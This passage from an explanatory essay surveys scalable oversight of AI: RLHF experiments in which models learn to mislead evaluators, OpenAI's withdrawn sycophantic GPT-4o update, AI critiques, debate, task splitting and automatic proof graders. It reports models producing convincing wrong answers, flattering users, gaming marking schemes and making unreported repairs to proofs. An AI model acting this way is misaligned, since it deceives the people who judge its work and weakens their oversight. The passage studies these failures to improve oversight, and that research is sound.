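The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

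Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so they were far weaker than current ones. The time limits were short, and evaluators could only judge whether an output was right, not comment on its parts. The programming reward was constructed rather than learned from labels. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63), but a developer could make it stricter by adding tests.

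### A dispute over the missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on the experiment, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage when scoring an answer. The language model received only the first 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of an average passage. According to GPT-4o, this was too little text to determine the right answer to 86 to 88% of the questions. When the researchers reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

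They repeated the training with the general reward model but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, correctness stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this reason and presents the training as standard practice. The defence is reasonable for the reward model, which without the passage resembles an evaluator who has no time to read. It is weaker for the language model, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally let the model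 read it, and without it the model could hardly improve except by becoming more persuasive.

The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one. Those conditions may resemble work on an unsolved research problem, but they are unrealistic for training a model to answer questions about a text. The critique covers programming in less detail. There, the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

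Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Even if those answers had, the training could still have been worthwhile. Suppose evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% after it, the same rates as in the original experiment. Accepted wrong answers would fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%, because the model would be wrong less often. But each wrong answer would be harder to catch, which matters if a single one can do great harm.

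### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products, where the feedback came from users rather than hired evaluators.

A related problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and decided by 27 April that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

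ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the update added these votes as a reward signal. OpenAI says a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting how agreeable the model became. The votes were one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that the votes alone were responsible.

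The tests before release missed the problem. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of votes that had helped to train the model, so its results could have the same bias towards agreeable replies. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who spent much longer with the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a model's release even when its test results are otherwise good.

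OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant, but may need weeks to find out whether the advice was any good. *RLHS* (2025) tested the effect of this delay with human participants in a marketplace setting. Users were slightly more satisfied at first with a model trained on immediate feedback, but their satisfaction fell significantly once they learned the outcomes. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences of the model's advice and collecting feedback only after the evaluator has seen them. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and for something like a hospital's two-year plan, an accurate simulation may be as hard to produce as a good judgement.

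## Giving evaluators help from AI

To reduce mistaken labels, a developer can give evaluators an AI assistant. The assistant may lower the cost of each judgement or help evaluators catch a larger share of errors. It may also do neither, and leave the developer relying on the assistant's judgement instead of the evaluator's.

### Critiques

A critique lists alleged flaws in an output. The evaluator checks each one against the output and then gives a verdict. The method relies on Leike's point that flaws are easier to confirm than to find.

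Researchers at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people evaluate summaries (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) and later code, using a model called CriticGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critiques helped people find flaws in both summaries and code, but also included problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to critique. Better models therefore help the evaluator only if their critiques improve faster than their errors become harder to find.

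How much an evaluator gains from an AI critic depends on whether they keep looking for errors themselves. Suppose a report contains ten errors, and an evaluator working alone finds six in three hours. The critic lists 12 errors, each of which takes five minutes to check. Five are invented and seven are real, including two that the evaluator would have missed.

| What the evaluator does | Time | Errors found |
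|---|---|---|
| Searches without help | 3 hours | 6 of 10 |
| Searches, then checks the list | 4 hours | 8 of 10 |
| Only checks the list | 1 hour | 7 of 10 |

An evaluator who checks only the critic's list is faster and finds more errors than one who searches alone, but will never find an error that the critic missed. The example assumes the evaluator recognises that the five flaws the critic invented are not real, which a non-expert might not.

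Some evidence suggests that, at least for AI systems, confirming an error is easier than judging a whole solution. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the same model do both for solutions to First Proof's research problems. The model gave a bad solution a higher rejection score than a good one 68% of the time, and a false claim of error a higher rejection score than a true one 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on either task. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some invented errors may be easy to dismiss.

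Nie and colleagues based a tool called OSVerify on this difference. One AI component lists as many possible errors as it can, and another decides whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The tool rejects a solution if it confirms any such error, and otherwise passes it to human experts. The researchers wanted it to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable.

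The effect on the experts' workload follows from a short formula. If a share p of solutions is correct, and the tool rejects a share r of the wrong ones and f of the correct ones, then

expert reviews per correct solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

The next table applies the rejection rates for the First Proof problems to a hypothetical case in which one solution in 20 is correct and a review takes 12 hours. "Voting" means asking a model for 16 verdicts on the whole solution.

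| Filter | Wrong solutions rejected | Reviews per correct solution | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 240 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 13.8 | 166 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 | 113 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62.3% | 8.5 | 102 |

In this example, OSVerify would halve the cost of finding a correct solution. But experts would still have to review every solution that passed, and more than eight in ten of those would be wrong. The solutions that passed might also be harder to judge than average, because the tool would already have removed the ones with errors it could confirm.

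The rates are rough. The test set had only 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allowed only one. Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the results, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new solutions. But they deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

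### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In the first sandwiching trial, Bowman and colleagues let participants choose what to ask the chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
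| Person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, so they were not just copying its answers. They learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, some asked whether each of the four options was true or false, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

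However, cross-examination took an average of 10.9 turns of conversation and two fresh starts per exam question. The method lets non-experts answer questions they otherwise couldn't, but it isn't obviously cheaper than paying an expert who knows the answer.

Participants also became overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The four people's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on only 81% of those and wrong on about 16. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible, because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

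Participants in the trial had an important advantage over real supervisors because they saw the right answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning worked. Nobody can provide this feedback when the right answer is unknown. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

### Debate

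A single AI assistant may defend its mistakes persuasively. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The judge may know less than either debater, but each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about a passage that the judges could not read. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy. For example, if one debater claims that the captain betrayed the crew, the other can quote a line that shows otherwise, which the judge could not have found alone.

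A judge who can read the passage may already have seen that line. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that debate works partly by retrieving evidence rather than by improving judgement. Two earlier studies by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. An evaluator of a long report falls between a judge who can see the text and one who can't, because they have access to every source but no time to read them all.

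Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate could supply better labels for training when no information is hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Neither side had to defend a position it did not hold, unlike debaters in many earlier experiments.

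They scored the judge with *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", F1 combines the share of such verdicts that are correct (P) with the share of such answers that the judge identifies (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything gets a macro-F1 of about 0.41, because the F1 for wrong answers is zero.

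For a sample of correct verdicts, the table also shows how often the judge worked through the answer on its own instead of relying on what the other models said.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
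| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three pairings where it helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections barely changed. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, since a false acceptance rewards a mistake. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them.

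Rebuttals after the opening statements made no measurable difference. The judge reached the same verdict with or without them 94 to 99% of the time. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by showing the judge one independent critique, which takes less computing than a full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful if developers train models to debate, which this experiment did not test.

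Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. All of the judges were also AI models. The tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could tell whether the critic was better than the judge. A developer evaluating a hospital plan or an argument about AI safety would have no answer key and would have to rely on the critic without knowing whether it was better. The researchers did not train any model on the labels, and a model trained on them might learn to produce errors that the critic misses.

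The gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system also matters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, compared four games, including debate and a search for backdoors hidden in code. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system chess players use:

chance that the weaker player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent has about a 9% chance of winning, and a player rated 800 points below has about a 1% chance. Oversight games can be less lopsided because the rules can favour the supervisor. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but that success fell in all of them as the supervised system grew stronger.

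Engels and colleagues studied a method in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Adding steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller, but every step has to work. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

### Splitting the task

A developer can also split a long output into parts that are easier to judge. Splitting let OpenAI's evaluators compare book summaries without reading whole books, and evaluators of shorter summaries agreed more closely with each other when they rated clause by clause. But splitting also caused a summary to describe an invitation to dance as a proposal of marriage.

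When a task is split among evaluators, errors that involve more than one part are the hardest to catch. A contract with 40 clauses has 780 pairs of clauses, and the clauses in any pair might contradict each other. Forty evaluators who each read one clause could miss every contradiction even if they made no mistakes. Someone has to read the whole contract or decide which clauses should be checked together. In the second case, the developer depends on that decision as well as on the evaluators.

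AI checkers have a similar problem. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models three sets of grading instructions. Under one set, the models had to check each step strictly, which made them reject many correct proofs. Those instructions lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty proofs, by up to 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suspect that the models objected to local inconsistencies that the proof's overall structure resolved.

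OSVerify is designed to avoid this by giving the model the whole problem and solution in every search. The model looks for errors in the full solution, then in each half, then in each quarter, for up to seven searches. Most of the benefit had appeared by the second round of cutting. The approach suits a model that can reread the whole solution seven times at little cost, but with an expert paid by the hour, the rereading would cancel much of what splitting was supposed to save.

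Splitting judging into stages can also backfire. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had models list a proof's errors before scoring it from zero to seven. For o4-mini, a weaker model, this reduced the average difference from the experts' scores, from 1.37 points to 1.25. For o3, a stronger model, the difference grew from 0.96 to 1.07. A procedure that helps a weak checker may hinder one that can already weigh the whole proof.

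### Automatic graders

Replacing the evaluator with an AI system saves the most human time. It works very well when the system only has to compare a short answer with an answer key. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's automatic grader accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers to olympiad problems and rejected 8 of 525 right ones.

Grading proofs is harder. Google's ProofAutoGrader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores a solution from zero to seven using the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Luong and colleagues compared its scores with human experts' scores for 14 public models on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion. For 170 internal systems on the advanced problems,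 it was 0.87.

These correlations compare each model's average score over 30 problems, so they measure how well the grader ranks models, not how often it grades a proof correctly. If its errors on single proofs were random and typically about two points, its error on a 30-proof average would be about 0.37 points. Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a grader that gave every model exactly one point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

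A separate test with single proofs gave much weaker results. Models had to place each solution in one of four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best of the five models chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. They used human grades for their main results on proofs and recommend that humans verify individual grades.

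Ma and colleagues looked more closely at how such graders fail. Their own grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five scores from o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Its scores were within one point of the experts' final score 77.7% of the time. When more than one expert marked the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The researchers then read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had scored differently from the experts. It scored proofs too high when they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even if the central claim was false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. It scored other proofs too low, for example by penalizing the same flaw twice.

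The marking scheme accounts for much of the grader's accuracy. Without it or a reference solution, o3's average error rose to 1.68 points, and it gave poor proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. An automatic grader therefore still depends on people having solved the problem, and open problems have no reference solution.

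ProofGrader could still be useful in training. When it chose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices averaged 4.14 points out of seven, compared with 4.62 for experts and 2.48 for a model that only judged proofs right or wrong. But choosing among 16 proofs exposes few of the grader's weaknesses. Training a model on its scores over many thousands of attempts could teach the model to imitate the structure of a marking scheme without proving the theorem.

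Naik and colleagues describe two ways AI checkers accept faulty proofs. A checker may repeat a flawed step in its own reasoning and approve it, or it may fill a gap with its own argument without noting that the proof lacked one. The second error resembles the unreported repairs that models make when they translate proofs into Lean. One set of instructions used this tendency to catch faulty proofs by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

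Models missed some errors with every set of instructions, and when told to look for errors, they wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The researchers got better results by having a model judge each proof 12 times, using eight different sets of instructions, and accepting the proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%, which brought some of them level with far larger ones. Varying the instructions can therefore help a model catch errors that it is able to recognise but would otherwise miss.

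### An error that 12 rounds of checks missed

A recent case suggests that repeating an AI check can give false reassurance. The Manin constant conjecture, in number theory, says that a number attached to certain elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie present an AI-assisted proof in *On The Manin Constant* (2026). Liu, one of the three, writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that 12 independent rounds of AI checks found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, and it suggested fixes.

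Twelve clean reports are convincing only if each check had a decent, independent chance of catching the error. If each had a 30% chance, all 12 would miss it just 1.4% of the time. Either each check had a much smaller chance, such as 5%, in which case all 12 would miss the error 54% of the time, or the checks tended to miss the same errors.

Liu describes a similar case involving a manuscript that another mathematician had written with AI help. OSVerify found a major error that an AI review had missed. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated it. The tool also found a mistake in each of 11 preprints by OpenAI. Nie and colleagues say that experts confirmed these mistakes and that the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

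The evidence comes from people with an interest in the tool. Liu is an author of both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper, and describes cases in which the tool succeeded. Liu doesn't report how many papers OSVerify passed that later turned out to be wrong, or how often an ordinary AI review caught something that OSVerify missed. The two accounts also differ on which models did the 12 rounds. Nie and colleagues name Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, while Liu lists those two and Claude Fable 5.1. Nie and colleagues add that human reviewers missed the error too.

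Still, authors have little reason to invent an error in their own draft, so the claim that repeated checks missed one is easier to believe than the claim that OSVerify is generally better. OSVerify found the error using GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that had missed it, so how a checker searches may matter as much as the model it runs on.

### When evaluators follow the assistant

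People who see a suggested answer before forming their own may stop looking for reasons to reject it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Bowman and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which found that simple explanations from an AI system generally led people to trust it too much and make worse joint decisions with it. People and AI systems also did worse together when the system gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

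Some participants in the sandwiching trial noticed this risk. They asked the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and one wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Some of the AI judges in the debate experiment also checked less when they had a critic's opinion. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the share of reviewed verdicts it checked fell from 82% to 31%.

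AI help can raise an evaluator's accuracy even when the evaluator contributes nothing. Suppose an evaluator working alone is right 75% of the time and an assistant is right 90% of the time. If the evaluator always follows the assistant, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they correct none of its mistakes, and the developer is paying a person to repeat its verdicts.

As a precaution, developers can record an evaluator's verdict before showing them the assistant's. This preserves an independent opinion, but the evaluator must first judge the output unaided, so the assistant helps catch more errors without lowering the cost of evaluation. Doing this for only a random sample of outputs would cost less, and developers could use the sample to estimate how often evaluators change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

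A checker that resembles the model it is checking may also miss the same errors. Ma and colleagues compared three AI graders and found that each was least accurate on proofs by its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but gave o3's proofs 0.09 too few. The inaccuracy was not always favouritism, since o3 was slightly too harsh on its own proofs.

Using a checker from another company should help, but perhaps not enough. The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study came from three companies and still repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. That doesn't prove they also missed the same errors, because reviewers can agree on the obvious flaws and differ on the rest. A developer could use Leike's planted-flaw test to see whether the checker catches errors that the assistant is known to have missed.
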